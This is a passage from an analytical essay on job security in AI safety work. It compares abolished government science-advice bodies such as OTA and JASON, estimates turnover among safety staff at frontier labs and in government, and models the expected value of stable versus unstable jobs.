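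The other argument for staying is that a successor might do the job less well. Suppose a tester would find six serious faults in the next year and her likely replacement would find four. By staying, she finds two more than the replacement would. If managers fix only half of the faults they hear about, her staying leads to one extra repair. That may well be worth a year of her time, since a single fault could be dangerous. The difference is larger if the company would replace her with someone who never objects, or would leave the post empty.

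Leaving makes most sense when a safety employee could pursue the job's original purpose elsewhere. It also stops her from lending her reputation to a purpose she doesn't share, which matters if the company points to its safety staff when politicians or recruits ask whether it is careful. She may also be more convincing from outside, which Miles Brundage gave as one of his reasons for leaving OpenAI in 2024. But she would no longer see models before their release, and the company would have one fewer internal objector.

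| | Favors staying | Favors leaving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Influence | Managers changed a launch or a test plan because her team objected | Managers heard the objections and went ahead every time |
| Knowledge | Her team sees models and results before the decision | Her team learns of a model shortly before the public does |
| Successor | The likely replacement is weaker or more compliant | A capable colleague would do much the same |
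| Other work | No other employer could support the research | Another employer has offered her the original job |

A single overruled objection is weak evidence that a safety job's purpose has changed, because good managers will sometimes overrule a safety team that is wrong. Several in a row on serious matters are much stronger evidence, especially if later incidents proved the team right. It also helps to decide in advance what would count as evidence. thezvi did this when he predicted that Anthropic would keep releasing models almost regardless of the risk, and promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if it ever took a long pause that seriously hurt the company. An employee who expects her objections to matter could set a similar test, such as whether they change at least one important decision within a year.

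## Abolished science-advice bodies as precedents

The US and British AI institutes have survived changes of name and purpose, but both date only from 2023, so older cases are a better guide to how governments end expert bodies. The US Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995, and a British minister abolished the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution in 2010. The Pentagon dropped a group of scientific advisers called JASON in 2019, but another agency kept it going. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed every member of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated serious hacks, and it has not replaced them.

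### What Congress created in 1972

In the 1960s, members of Congress relied on executive agencies for much of their technical advice, often from the same officials who wanted money for a program. Representative Chuck Mosher complained that the agencies' experts left Congress "constantly outmanned and outgunned". In October 1972, Congress passed the Technology Assessment Act, which set up the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to tell lawmakers early about the likely benefits and harms of new technology. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* gives a detailed history of what followed.

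OTA's founders tried to stop either party from controlling it. Six senators and six representatives, half from each party, sat on its governing board, and the chair alternated between the two chambers. The board appointed the director for up to six years, could remove the director early, and could issue subpoenas by majority vote. OTA's reports set out options and left the choice to Congress.

Only OTA's board, its director or the chair of a congressional committee could start a study. A committee's senior minority member could request one, but only through the chair. Democrats controlled the House until January 1995, so no House Republican had ever chaired a committee that ordered an OTA study. Many of the Republicans who then took control probably had little reason to see the office as serving them.

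OTA's budget grew from $2 million in fiscal 1974 to $21.3 million in fiscal 1995, though after inflation it peaked in fiscal 1992. From 1985 Congress limited the office to 143 permanent employees. Official staff counts of about 200 in the early 1990s may include contractors, whom OTA hired for specialist knowledge. In just over two decades, OTA produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents.

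### The case against the office

OTA assessments often took 18 months or more, partly because outside experts reviewed them. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said in 2001 that too many reports had arrived well after Congress had made its decision. OTA's defenders answered that its staff also gave briefings, testimony and informal advice. Informal advice leaves few records, so it's hard to say how much the delays mattered.

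The best-known accusation of bias concerned the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned shield against nuclear missiles. In a 1984 paper, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused OTA staff of trying to discredit the plan and cited experts at the Los Alamos laboratory who doubted the accuracy of OTA's study. OTA's director asked three analysts to review the study, and they told him not to withdraw it. Heritage considered them unsympathetic to missile defense too, though it praised OTA's independence and quality control in the same paper. Representative Rush Holt said decades later that OTA had seen that the technology wouldn't work as claimed. An evenly split board couldn't settle this kind of dispute, because people who support a program tend to see bias in any report that predicts its failure.

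In 1995 the main argument for abolishing the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was that it duplicated work done elsewhere. The Democratic senator Jim Sasser had passed on the same complaint from his colleagues in 1979. The Republicans who won both chambers in November 1994 had pledged to cut Congress's own staff. According to *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, the Senate Republican Policy Committee thought the Congressional Research Service, which answers lawmakers' research questions, could probably take over many of OTA's duties.

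Ron Packard, the Republican who led the case for closure in the House, admitted that OTA had "done a good job" and employed solid professionals. He wanted to close it because the research service and Congress's auditors, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), also had scientists. Better work by OTA's staff would not have answered that objection.

The House never appointed its members to OTA's board that year, so the senators ran it alone. Some Republicans still tried to save the work. Amo Houghton proposed moving most of OTA's analysts and money to the research service. His colleague Henry Hyde said this would cut 50 of 190 jobs and reduce the budget from $22 million to $15 million. The Senate Appropriations Committee objected that a merger would harm the research service because the two organizations worked so differently, and the transfer never became law. Congress instead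 provided $3.6 million to close OTA, whose funding ended in February 1996.

### Where the work went and why OTA never came back

Under Houghton's plan, about 140 people would have kept jobs in Congress. Without it, no agency had to hire them, and they had to find new work individually.

OTA's functions had no clear successor either. Congress briefly asked the National Academies, a group of private nonprofits that advise the government, for more studies, but its requests soon fell back to their earlier level. GAO published a trial assessment in 2002 on using biometrics at the border. By April 2020 it had completed 16 technology assessments, fewer than one a year. In 2019 it set up a science and technology team of 49 people and planned to expand it to as many as 140, close to OTA's former staff limit. Congress had wanted the work after all, but about 23 years had passed since OTA closed, and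 an analyst who was 40 at the closure would have been 63.

Congress never repealed the 1972 act, so it could reopen OTA by giving it money and appointing a board. Supporters tried repeatedly to restore its funding. A bill that Holt introduced in 2003 had 65 cosponsors and would have authorized $20 million a year. Later amendments would have provided only $2.5 million and failed; the 2016 vote was 179 to 223. In 2019 the House approved $6 million, but the final budget did not include it.

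Money was one obstacle, because several of these amendments would have taken it from the upkeep of congressional buildings. According to the R Street Institute's *Rebuilding a technology assessment office in Congress*, conservatives in particular were also still wary of OTA's political history and doubted whether its methods suited Congress. GAO's new role also revived the charge that OTA would be duplicative. A 2019 study that Congress commissioned from the National Academy of Public Administration recommended that GAO do more of this work and did not evaluate reopening OTA. Michael McCord, a member of the study's panel, explained that for 25 years Congress had chosen not to reopen it.

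Congress can revive a body it has defunded. The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on their procedures, also lost its funding in 1995, and Congress restarted it in 2009 with $1.5 million.

### JASON finds another customer

JASON began advising the Pentagon in 1960 and had about 50 members in 2019, according to Gizmodo. Most were academics with other jobs. The nonprofit MITRE Corporation managed the group under a five-year Pentagon contract. Lobner explains that other government agencies could order and pay for studies through the same contract. JASON therefore had several customers but depended on one contract, much as a grantee funded by several of the Future Fund's regrantors still depended on FTX.

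The Pentagon's contract for the JASON advisory panel expired on 31 March 2019, three days after the Pentagon canceled the process for replacing it. *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel* (Aftergood, 2019) reported that the news came out at a House hearing on 9 April. Pentagon officials presented the decision as a way to save money, according to Gizmodo's *Secretive Group of Elite Scientists Saved From Pentagon Budget Cuts*. Ellen Williams, JASON's vice chair, warned that the group might effectively disband after its spring meeting and was unlikely to recover, International Business Times reported.

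On 25 April the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, gave JASON a contract that ran until the end of January 2020, according to Physics World's *Last-minute intervention saves JASON government advisory panel from closure* (2019). JASON was preparing three studies for the agency, on the cybersecurity of operating equipment, the detection of nuclear explosions and the aging of plutonium (Gaulkin, *A golden reprieve for JASON*, 2019). The group has continued to write reports since that contract ended.

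Twenty-eight lawmakers, mostly Democrats, also asked the Pentagon to explain itself, but their letter was dated 3 May, after the rescue (Leone 2019, *Gang of Lawmakers Seeks Answers on JASON Transfer to NNSA*). Public attention may have helped, since a congressman had exposed the cancellation in April. NNSA's unfinished studies probably mattered more, because NNSA had its own budget and the studies gave it a reason to act within weeks.

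### Britain abolishes a commission it had praised

The Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution had advised British governments since 1970. In 2008 the environment department, Defra, called the commission's reports "highly influential" and promised it a stable budget, about £1 million for 2008–09. On 22 July 2010 a new environment secretary, Caroline Spelman, announced that she was abolishing it. Defra arguably kept its promise, which covered only the spending period that ended in March 2011, about when the commission closed.

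The announcement came ten weeks after a new coalition government took office and three months before its wider spending review. Defra gave two reasons: the government had to reduce the deficit, and it now had many other sources of expert advice on the environment, whereas in 1970 there had been very few. The Independent reported that the department had to cut its £3 billion annual budget by at least £750 million over four years.

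The commission cost roughly one three-thousandth of the department's budget, so closing it could hardly have reduced the deficit much. But Spelman had also promised to reduce the number of public bodies, and the commission counted as one of about 90, however small its budget.

On the same day she withdrew her department's funding from the Sustainable Development Commission, which also closed in 2011. The governments of all four UK nations jointly owned the commission, but this did not save it because the other owners would not replace the lost money.

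### A review board without members

President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021. Its members, up to 20 people from government and industry, investigated major hacks and published recommendations. The government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, appointed the members and funded the board, according to MeriTalk. The board completed three reviews. In the last, it blamed Microsoft's poor security for a Chinese break-in to the company's email service.

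The board was investigating Chinese hacks of at least nine telecommunications companies when Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025. That day, the acting homeland security secretary, Benjamine Huffman, ended the membership of all his department's advisory committees in a memo quoted in Defense One's *DHS guts cyber review board as Trump moves against ‘misuse of resources’* (2025). The positions that board members lost carried no salary, according to Corporate Compliance Insights.

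Huffman invited the dismissed members to reapply. The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB* also quotes Mark Green, the Republican chairman of the House homeland security committee, who argued that the new leadership should be free to appoint other members or change the board's structure. That was a reasonable argument for new members, but the administration hasn't appointed any. Troy Edgar, Trump's nominee for deputy secretary, told senators that the board had been "going in the wrong direction" and would return at the right time.

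The cyber board that Trump had emptied was still vacant in November 2026, Hanson (2026) reported in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*, after computer failures at Microsoft, the aviation regulator and other large institutions. Officials had not linked any of the failures to hackers. CISA would also have had trouble supporting a new board, because it had lost about a third of its staff and was hiring again, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*.

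### What helped and what didn't

| | OTA | JASON | Royal Commission | Cyber Safety Review Board |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal basis | Act of Congress | Contract | Royal warrant | Executive order |
| Source of money | Congress's yearly budget | Pentagon contract, with other agencies paying for their own studies | One department | One agency |
| Main clients | Congressional committees | Several agencies | Ministers and Parliament | Homeland security officials, the president and industry |
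| Support when threatened | Members of both parties, but too few Republicans | Another agency, mostly Democratic lawmakers | No other department took it over | Mainly Democrats |
| Public output | About 750 documents | Some public reports, some classified | Public reports | Three public reports |
| Age when threatened | 23 years | 59 years | 40 years | 3 years |
| Result | Closed | Survived | Closed | Empty |

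OTA was abolished despite publishing a lot, and the Royal Commission despite official praise. Having a client willing to pay mattered more than the number of clients. The one body that survived had a client that was waiting for particular studies, could pay for them, and could take over the contract quickly.

OTA, the Royal Commission and the cyber board all lost their funding or members within a year of a new party taking power. In each case the new party could say that its opponents had built or favored the body, and could name someone else to do the work, such as GAO for OTA's studies or CISA for the telecommunications investigation. It is harder to close a body on those grounds when nobody else can plausibly claim to do its work.

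### Whether a law would have protected them

Only OTA, of the four, was created by statute, yet JASON and the Royal Commission both lasted longer. Four cases can't prove that such laws offer no protection, especially since all four are bodies that somebody tried to end. The Congressional Research Service and GAO are also statutory, and both survived 1995.

A law mainly protects a body from an official acting alone. Huffman could dismiss the cyber board's members with a memo, but no cabinet secretary could have closed OTA that way. OTA's opponents needed a majority in both chambers and the president's signature. They didn't need to repeal the statute, because Congress had to approve OTA's funding every year and a single refusal was enough to close it. The surviving statute later made it easier for Congress to reopen the office, but it didn't keep analysts paid after the funding ended.

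DFRLab's *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) recommended putting the cyber board into law so that it could withstand political pressure, almost a year before Huffman's memo. Congress is now considering similar legislation. In September 2026, Senator Edward Markey proposed a five-member board that would investigate cyber incidents, including those involving AI, could issue subpoenas, and would have to publish its findings, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*. A bipartisan bill for a cyber and AI review board followed in November, according to DiMolfetta's *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (2026).

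According to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*, the president would appoint the members of Markey's board and the Senate would confirm them. A president who disliked the board could leave its seats empty, as the House did with its half of OTA's board in 1995.

### How far this applies to the AI institutes

OTA is the closest precedent for employees of an AI institute because it had a full-time staff, whereas JASON, the Royal Commission and the cyber board relied mainly on part-time members with other jobs. Neither AI institute has its own statute, so both could end more easily than OTA did. A minister could close the British institute with an announcement, as Spelman did with the Royal Commission.

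The institutes also test AI systems. The 1972 act effectively ruled out such work for OTA by barring it from running laboratories or test facilities. Packard could claim that other congressional staff would write the same kind of report, but a team with secure computers, working test methods and companies' permission to examine unreleased models would be harder to replace. An agency waiting for a test result might also have a reason to step in, as NNSA did for JASON.

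AI companies are less useful than other government agencies for keeping a testing institute open. OpenAI has lobbied to preserve the US institute's role, but if it paid for the institute, the testers would depend on a company whose models they test. Another government agency could pay without creating that conflict. For an evaluator worried about her job, a signed agreement with a second agency that pays for tests is better evidence of security than a long list of cooperating companies.

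The US institute is more vulnerable to the charge of duplication than to the charge of slowness, because its staff can test a model before release. Trump's order of June 2026 gave the classified cyber tests to other agencies, and in October the White House put a senior Pentagon official in charge of designing a system for AI companies to report incidents. That month NIST, the institute's parent agency, published advice on such incidents with the National Security Agency and CISA, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). Joint work could make these agencies allies of the institute, but a future critic like Packard could also argue that they should take over all of its testing.

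A law of its own would probably help the US institute more than it helped OTA, because officials, not Congress, have caused most of the institute's troubles so far. The law would also need to secure access to companies' models. OTA could demand information from federal agencies, and its board could subpoena witnesses and documents, but the AI institutes test models by voluntary agreement. They could lose access to the important models even if they kept their staff and budget.

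## How often safety jobs end or change

No employer or researcher seems to publish an exit rate for AI safety staff. Famous cases show how safety jobs end, but not how often. The available figures cover a few dozen people at one company, a company's entire staff, or whole industries and governments.

### Fourteen of about thirty at OpenAI

The closest thing to a turnover figure for safety staff comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2024. In August 2024, he said that about 30 people there had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 remained (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). About 14 people, or 47%, had left, in what he called a slow and steady exodus during 2024.

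Kokotajlo was counting people who worked on the long-term risks of very capable AI, not those who made OpenAI's current products safer. He didn't publish a list, and it is unclear whether he included himself. He had left OpenAI four months earlier, so he probably relied on memory and on friends who still worked there. Goldman's list of ten people who had left, including Sutskever and Leike, supports much of the count.

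OpenAI did not comment before the article appeared. In a statement added the next day, a spokesperson said the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate" about AI risks was crucial, but did not confirm or dispute the numbers.

Kokotajlo thought people were "individually giving up", so most of these exits were probably resignations. Some who left, such as Leike and Schulman, continued the same kind of work at Anthropic. Some of the 16 who stayed had changed teams when OpenAI dissolved Superalignment, though Kokotajlo said they could work on similar projects. His figure overstates how many people left the field and doesn't count role changes among those who stayed.

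### Retention at the frontier labs

SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups, estimated how many employees were still at each company two years after joining. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported newer figures from the British data company Zeki, which compared how many people joined each company with how many left.

| Company | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Hazard rate per year | People hired for each one who left (Zeki) |
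| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 80% | 0.11 | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 0.12 | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 0.20 | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 0.22 | 3 (2025) |

Neither source separates safety staff from everyone else. SignalFire's figures cover employees of all kinds and come from LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves and may not keep up to date. Its figure for Meta covers the whole company because LinkedIn doesn't list Meta's AI staff separately. SignalFire also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it uses its data to help with hiring at the startups it invests in. Zeki tracked only researchers and engineers and also relied on public information.

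TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* says that Anthropic's 80% retention rate covers people hired between 2021 and early 2023. Most of Anthropic's current staff joined later, and their retention rate may be higher or lower.

### From a retention rate to a hazard rate

A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a job ends, given that it has lasted so far. If a share *S* of a group is still there after *t* years, and the risk stays the same throughout, the hazard rate is:

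$$h = -\frac{\ln S}{t}$$

If a company keeps 80% of its staff for one year, its hazard rate is −ln(0.80), or about 0.22 per year. This is slightly higher than 20% because the group shrinks during the year. If the company starts with 100 people and 20 leave, those 20 departures come from an average staff of about 90.

Anthropic's 80% retention rate covers two years, so its hazard rate is about 0.11 per year. Treating the 80% as an annual figure would double that estimate.

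The rates in the table include voluntary exits, such as a researcher leaving Anthropic to start her own company, so none of them measures the risk of losing a job involuntarily. Zeki found that 60% of the technical staff who left Google DeepMind in the past year went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. Most of those who moved to these companies probably had an offer before they resigned.

The formula also assumes a steady risk, which is wrong for fixed-term contracts. The Future of Humanity Institute extended about 30% of its contracts. For a three-year contract, that gives an average hazard rate of 0.40 per year, but the actual risk was small for three years and then about 70% on the last day.

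At the annual rate of 0.20 that SignalFire's figures give for OpenAI as a whole, about four people in a group of 30 would leave in eight months. Kokotajlo counted about 14. Even if he was wrong by several people, AGI safety staff were leaving much faster that year than OpenAI's employees usually did. That rate may not have continued, since he gave the interview because so many had just left.

### Why hiring ratios can mislead

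A high ratio of hires to exits may only mean that a company is growing. Suppose two companies each start the year with 100 employees and lose 10 during it. One hires 20 people and the other hires 110. Their ratios are 2 and 11, although the original employees were equally likely to leave at both companies.

SignalFire's assessment of Meta depended on the measure it used. In May 2025, Meta had the lowest two-year retention of the four companies. Three months later, SignalFire called it the "Best in Show" among big technology companies because two engineers had joined for each one who left. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) explains that OpenAI's and Anthropic's short histories made their retention hard to assess.

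Zeki's growth figures allow a rough correction. OpenAI's technical staff has grown by about 97% a year since 2022. If a company grows from 100 people to 197 in a year and hires 5.7 people for each one who leaves, it loses about 21 people, or 14% of its average staff. The same calculation gives about 4% for Anthropic, which grew by 152% a year. These estimates could easily be several percentage points off because they combine average growth since 2022 with hiring ratios for 2025, but SignalFire also found that people were leaving OpenAI at a higher rate than Anthropic.

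A company can also retain people while ending their roles. The paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, had 29 authors, and 13 have left DeepMind since the paper came out in 2021. That is a hazard rate of about 0.12 per year, the same as SignalFire's figure for the whole company. But the *Financial Times* reported in July 2026 that DeepMind had reassigned most of the original authors within a year. Although they were not safety researchers, their case shows how a retention figure can leave out most changes to people's work.

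### Comparison with other employers

| Group | Measure | Date | Figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All US employees | Median time with current employer | January 2026 | 4.1 years |
| US information industry | Median time with current employer | January 2026 | 4.9 years |
| US federal employees | Median time with current employer | January 2026 | 7.0 years |
| Engineers at 12 large technology companies | Share leaving per year | Reported June 2026 | About 9% |
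| Staff of 22 US federal agencies | Share leaving in the year | 2025 | 17.6% |
| UK academics | Share on fixed-term contracts | 2023–24 | 29% |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employee Tenure in 2026* (2026) reports a median tenure of 3.0 years for workers aged 25 to 34, who are probably a closer match for many safety researchers than the workforce as a whole. Tenure here means how long people have been in their jobs so far, not how long those jobs will last.

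Tenure is a poor measure of job security at a fast-growing company. If Anthropic's technical staff grew by 152% in a year, at least 60% of the staff at the end of that year had joined during it. The median tenure would be less than a year even if nobody had ever left.

The 9% for engineers comes from SignalFire (2026), which put the figure for sales and design staff at about 13%. Meta is one of the 12 companies, yet its two-year retention in the earlier report implies that about 20% of new employees left each year. New hires usually leave faster than long-time employees, which probably explains much of the difference. Comparing the frontier labs' two-year retention with the 9% therefore doesn't show that the labs are unusually insecure.

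### Federal employees and university researchers

GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) counted 377,722 departures from 22 agencies in 2025. The Commerce Department, which includes the US AI testing institute, lost 23.4% of its average workforce, and the National Science Foundation lost 43.1%. These figures cover whole agencies, so they don't give a separate rate for the institute.

Of those who left, 83% retired or resigned, including about 129,000 who accepted an offer of several months' paid leave before resigning. These exits count as voluntary in the figures, though many people accepted the offer while the administration was preparing layoffs. Only about 6,700 lost their jobs during probation and 6,300 in formal layoffs.

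The government's personnel office counted 17,000 layoffs, according to Bloomberg's *Federal Workforce’s Toll After a Year of DOGE and Trump* (2025). GAO's total differs from this count partly because it leaves out some agencies, including the foreign aid agency USAID, which shrank from 4,895 employees to 258.

New federal employees left somewhat faster than others in 2025. A GAO study of 11 agencies found that about 19% of probationary staff left that year, compared with about 15% of all staff, according to E&E News' *Under Trump 2.0, new feds make a quick exit*. The share of the federal workforce with less than two years' service fell from 16.2% to 10.3% during the year, according to the Pew Research Center. Part of that fall must be due to the hiring freeze, because few new employees replaced those who passed two years.

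British universities had 71,715 academics on fixed-term contracts in 2023–24, according to Fitzmaurice (2026) in *HEC Discussion Paper*. Times Higher Education's *Number of academics working in the UK falls for first time* gives a total of 246,930 academics that year, so 29% were on fixed-term contracts.

Fixed-term contracts are much more common among academics who only do research. About 41,000 of the fixed-term staff were not in teaching-only jobs. Research-only jobs made up 21% of academic posts the following year, according to Times Higher Education's *UK academia risks becoming a two-tier workforce*, or roughly 51,000. If all 41,000 were in research-only jobs, about 80% of those jobs were fixed-term. The true share must be lower, because some of the 41,000 both teach and do research.

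The number of UK academics fell to 244,755 in 2024–25, the first drop in ten years of records. Most of those who lost their jobs held temporary or teaching-focused posts, according to Times Higher Education's *Teaching-only and temporary roles bear brunt of UK jobs cull* (2026).

### Growth in safety posts

The forum author who estimated that there were about 400 safety staff in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025 also modeled the growth in technical staff since 2010 and put it at about 21% a year. The author estimated that the policy and advocacy workforce grew from 100 to 500 in three years, but some of that increase may be due to the author finding more organizations. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university research group, replied that the post undercounted its technical safety staff, listing ten when it had about 18.

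In March 2026 Olson counted about 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of their combined workforce, according to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of her column. About six months earlier, the forum author had counted about 105 at the first three companies. Adding xAI explains little of the difference, since it had only two or three safety staff in 2026. The companies may have hired, but most of the difference probably comes from who counts as safety staff. Mentat points out that alignment research, policy, and trust and safety are different jobs.

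In late 2025 MATS Research, which trains people for careers in AI safety, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the staff they needed. It described its findings as impressions rather than a quantitative study. Interviews about hiring needs don't measure how often people leave, and neither do headcounts. A field that grows from 900 people to 1,100 may have gained 200 people and lost none, or gained 500 and lost 300.

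### How long named teams lasted

The table lists some of the teams and institutes from earlier cases. A date means at least some staff suffered that loss, and a dash means there is no clear sign of it.

| Unit | Started | Pay stopped | Role ended | Team ended | Purpose changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future of Humanity Institute | 2005 | By April 2024 | By April 2024 | April 2024 | – |
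| MIRI's Agent Foundations team | 2013 | June 2024 | June 2024 | June 2024 | – |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | 2017 | – | – | – | – |
| FTX Future Fund | February 2022 | November 2022 | November 2022 | November 2022 | – |
| OpenAI Superalignment | July 2023 | – | May 2024 | May 2024 | May 2024 |
| OpenAI Preparedness | October 2023 | – | July 2026 | July 2026 (disputed) | – |
| UK AI Security Institute | 2023 | – | Unclear | – | February 2025 |
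| US AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | Unclear | April 2026 | – | June 2025 |
| OpenAI AGI Readiness | Unclear | – | October 2024 | October 2024 | October 2024 |
| OpenAI Mission Alignment | September 2024 | – | Early 2026 | Early 2026 | Early 2026 |
| Virtue AI staff at Meta | June 2026 | About October 2026 | About October 2026 | About October 2026 | – |

Some of the dates are uncertain. The newsletter Obsolete says OpenAI set up the Preparedness team in December 2023, two months later than the date in the table.

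Six of these units have a known start date and an undisputed end, and four of the six lasted less than a year and a half. Safety teams may not be as short-lived as these figures suggest, because journalists report closures far more often than they report that a team has survived another year, and the table leaves out dozens of groups that have continued without making news. Three units in the table still exist, so their full lifespans are unknown.

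Safety teams can seem much shorter-lived than they are if you ignore the ones that still exist. Suppose 20 teams start on the same day and each has a 10% chance of ending in any year. After three years, about five will have ended, and those five will have lasted a year and a half on average. Someone who has heard only of those five might think that safety teams last 18 months, when the average team in this example would last almost ten years.

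A better method is to divide the number of closures by the total time all the teams have run. The five closed teams ran for about 7.5 years in total and the 15 that are still open for 45 years, so there were five closures in 52.5 team-years, or about 10% a year.

Even an accurate rate of team closures would not measure job loss, because it would count teams whose members were reassigned, such as Superalignment, along with teams whose members lost their jobs.

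The forum author's 2025 list has 70 entries for technical groups, with the year each began. The groups had been running for about 280 years in total, and the author marked three as closed, all in 2024. This gives a rough closure rate for whole organizations of about 1% a year. The three were MIRI, which still exists; the Future of Humanity Institute; and a New York University group led by Sam Bowman, who now works at Anthropic.

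The true rate is probably higher than 1%, because the author built the list by searching the web in 2025 and likely missed groups that had already disappeared. The list also omits team closures inside companies. For example, it counts OpenAI as one surviving organization, although OpenAI had dissolved two safety teams by then.

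## How instability changes the value of a job

People choosing between a steady employer and a volatile one often reason like this:

1. A job at an unstable employer is likely to end sooner.
2. Once a job ends, it stops producing anything of value.
3. The next job is likely to be worse.
4. An unstable job is therefore worth less than a stable one that looks equally good today.

The argument is reasonable, but it leaves out the size of the discount. Unstable jobs in AI safety often come with advantages, such as access to the newest models, and many would still be worth taking if the discount were small.

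### How long the job lasts

When an employer is unstable, an employee sometimes loses their role but keeps their pay. OpenAI's history of dissolving teams should therefore worry someone who wants to finish a particular research project there more than someone who mainly needs a salary.

The risk of losing a job also changes over a career. *Searching for Job Security and the Consequences of Job Loss* (Jarosch, 2023) models a labor market in which some jobs are more secure than others and people keep looking for better ones. In the online supplement, Jarosch proves that in this model a person's expected chance of losing a job falls steadily with the time since they were last unemployed, because people move toward more secure jobs. If AI safety works the same way, a researcher in her first job after unemployment faces a higher risk than the average for all staff.

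### What people keep when a job ends

A job can keep producing value after it ends, and the claim that it doesn't is the weakest part of the argument. Other people can still use a published paper or a test method after its author's team has gone. The author also keeps what 80,000 Hours' *How to get good at something useful* calls career capital: skills, connections, credentials, character and savings.

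Some evidence suggests that skills survive the loss of a job. Acabbi, Alati and Mazzone studied 25 years of Italian private-sector employment records in *The Collapse of Human Capital Ladders in Recessions* (2026). They found that a year's experience at one of the most productive firms raised a worker's wages more than twice as much as a year at one of the least productive, and that the gain lasted through later unemployment.

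This helps some unstable employers more than others. Acabbi and colleagues also note that layoffs are more common at less productive firms, where people learn less. Frontier labs may be an exception, since 80,000 Hours considers them among the best places to learn about AI. A small nonprofit that is always about to run out of money may teach its staff much less, although someone with a good mentor could still learn a lot there.

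Some work loses its value when the job ends. An evaluator at the US testing institute can't show a new employer her unpublished reports, and a half-finished experiment may be useless to anyone else. People can also pick up bad habits of thought on the job. Some of the people 80,000 Hours consulted warned that working at a frontier lab might lead someone to take AI risks less seriously because of social pressure rather than good arguments.

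### Whether the next job is worse

People who lose a job usually earn less for years. Athey, Simon and colleagues (2023), in *The Heterogeneous Earnings Impact of Job Loss Across Workers, Establishments, and Markets*, compared Swedish workers whose workplaces closed with similar workers whose workplaces did not. Annual earnings fell by 24% in the short run, and about a third of the loss remained after ten years.

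Losses varied widely around that average. The tenth of workers predicted to suffer most lost almost half their earnings, about eight times as much as the least affected tenth. Young, well-educated people in cities who worked outside manufacturing lost only modest amounts. Many safety researchers fit that description, so the average probably overstates their losses.

*Heterogeneous Effects of Job Displacement on Earnings* (2020) examined people who lost their jobs at the height of the Great Recession. They earned 39% less on average, but an estimated 28% earned more than they would have if they had kept their jobs. The estimate assumes that they would otherwise have kept their rank in the earnings distribution.

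The next job may also be less secure. Jarosch estimated a model on German social security records and found that people who had lost one job tended to start again in jobs that were easier to lose, and that this was the main reason the damage from unemployment lasted so long.

The closest comparison for grant-funded safety researchers comes from American biomedical laboratories. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) compares laboratories whose main federal grant was renewed more than 30 days late with those whose grant was renewed on time. It includes only grants that the government eventually renewed.

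In laboratories with a single grant of this kind, the delay made staff three percentage points, or about 40%, more likely to have no US job. Those who kept working in the US earned 20% less than their peers. The earnings result is less certain than the employment result because it covers only people who had US jobs in every later year. Even brief delays pushed people out of US jobs, and delays of over 90 days had no larger effect.

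The delays hurt students and postdocs most, while Tham and colleagues found no effect on where faculty worked. About 87% of the people the delays pushed out of US employment went on to publish less actively, in addition to losing pay.

The best-known people to leave AI safety jobs have done much better than the former MIRI researcher who had to ask the public for monthly donations. Seven OpenAI staff, for example, left in 2021 to start Anthropic, partly because of disagreements about safety. But people who resign can choose when to go, and the researcher's experience may be more typical of less well-known people.

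A lab job can also make some later jobs harder to get. 80,000 Hours warns that governments and independent evaluators may be wary of someone who has worked at a frontier lab, especially if they still own shares in it. Collin Burns appears to have lost the top job at the US testing institute because he had worked at Anthropic.

Most of these studies measure pay, which is a poor guide to how much good a person does. A researcher who leaves a lab for a nonprofit may take a large pay cut but do more useful work, so she has to compare the two jobs separately on pay and on how much good her work would do.

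### A model of two jobs

A simple model shows how much depends on what happens after a job ends. Suppose a job has a constant hazard rate of *h* per year, so the chance that it has lasted until time *t* is $e^{-ht}$. Adding up that chance over *T* years gives the expected time in the role:

$$\int_0^T e^{-ht}\,dt = \frac{1-e^{-hT}}{h}$$

Suppose a person is planning for the next four years. The stable job has a hazard rate of 0.1 and is worth 1 a year. The unstable job has a hazard rate of 0.3 and is worth 1.3 a year, perhaps because it offers better colleagues and more computing power. All these numbers are invented, and "worth" can stand for whatever the person cares about.

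| | Stable job | Unstable job |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that it ends within four years | 33% | 70% |
| Expected years in the role | 3.30 | 2.33 |
| Value per year in the role | 1 | 1.3 |
| Total value if nothing follows | 3.30 | 3.03 |
| Total value if a job worth 0.7 a year follows after six months | 3.67 | 3.95 |

The stable job is worth more if the person finds no other job after the unstable one ends, but the unstable job is worth more if, after a six-month gap, they can find another job worth 0.7 a year.

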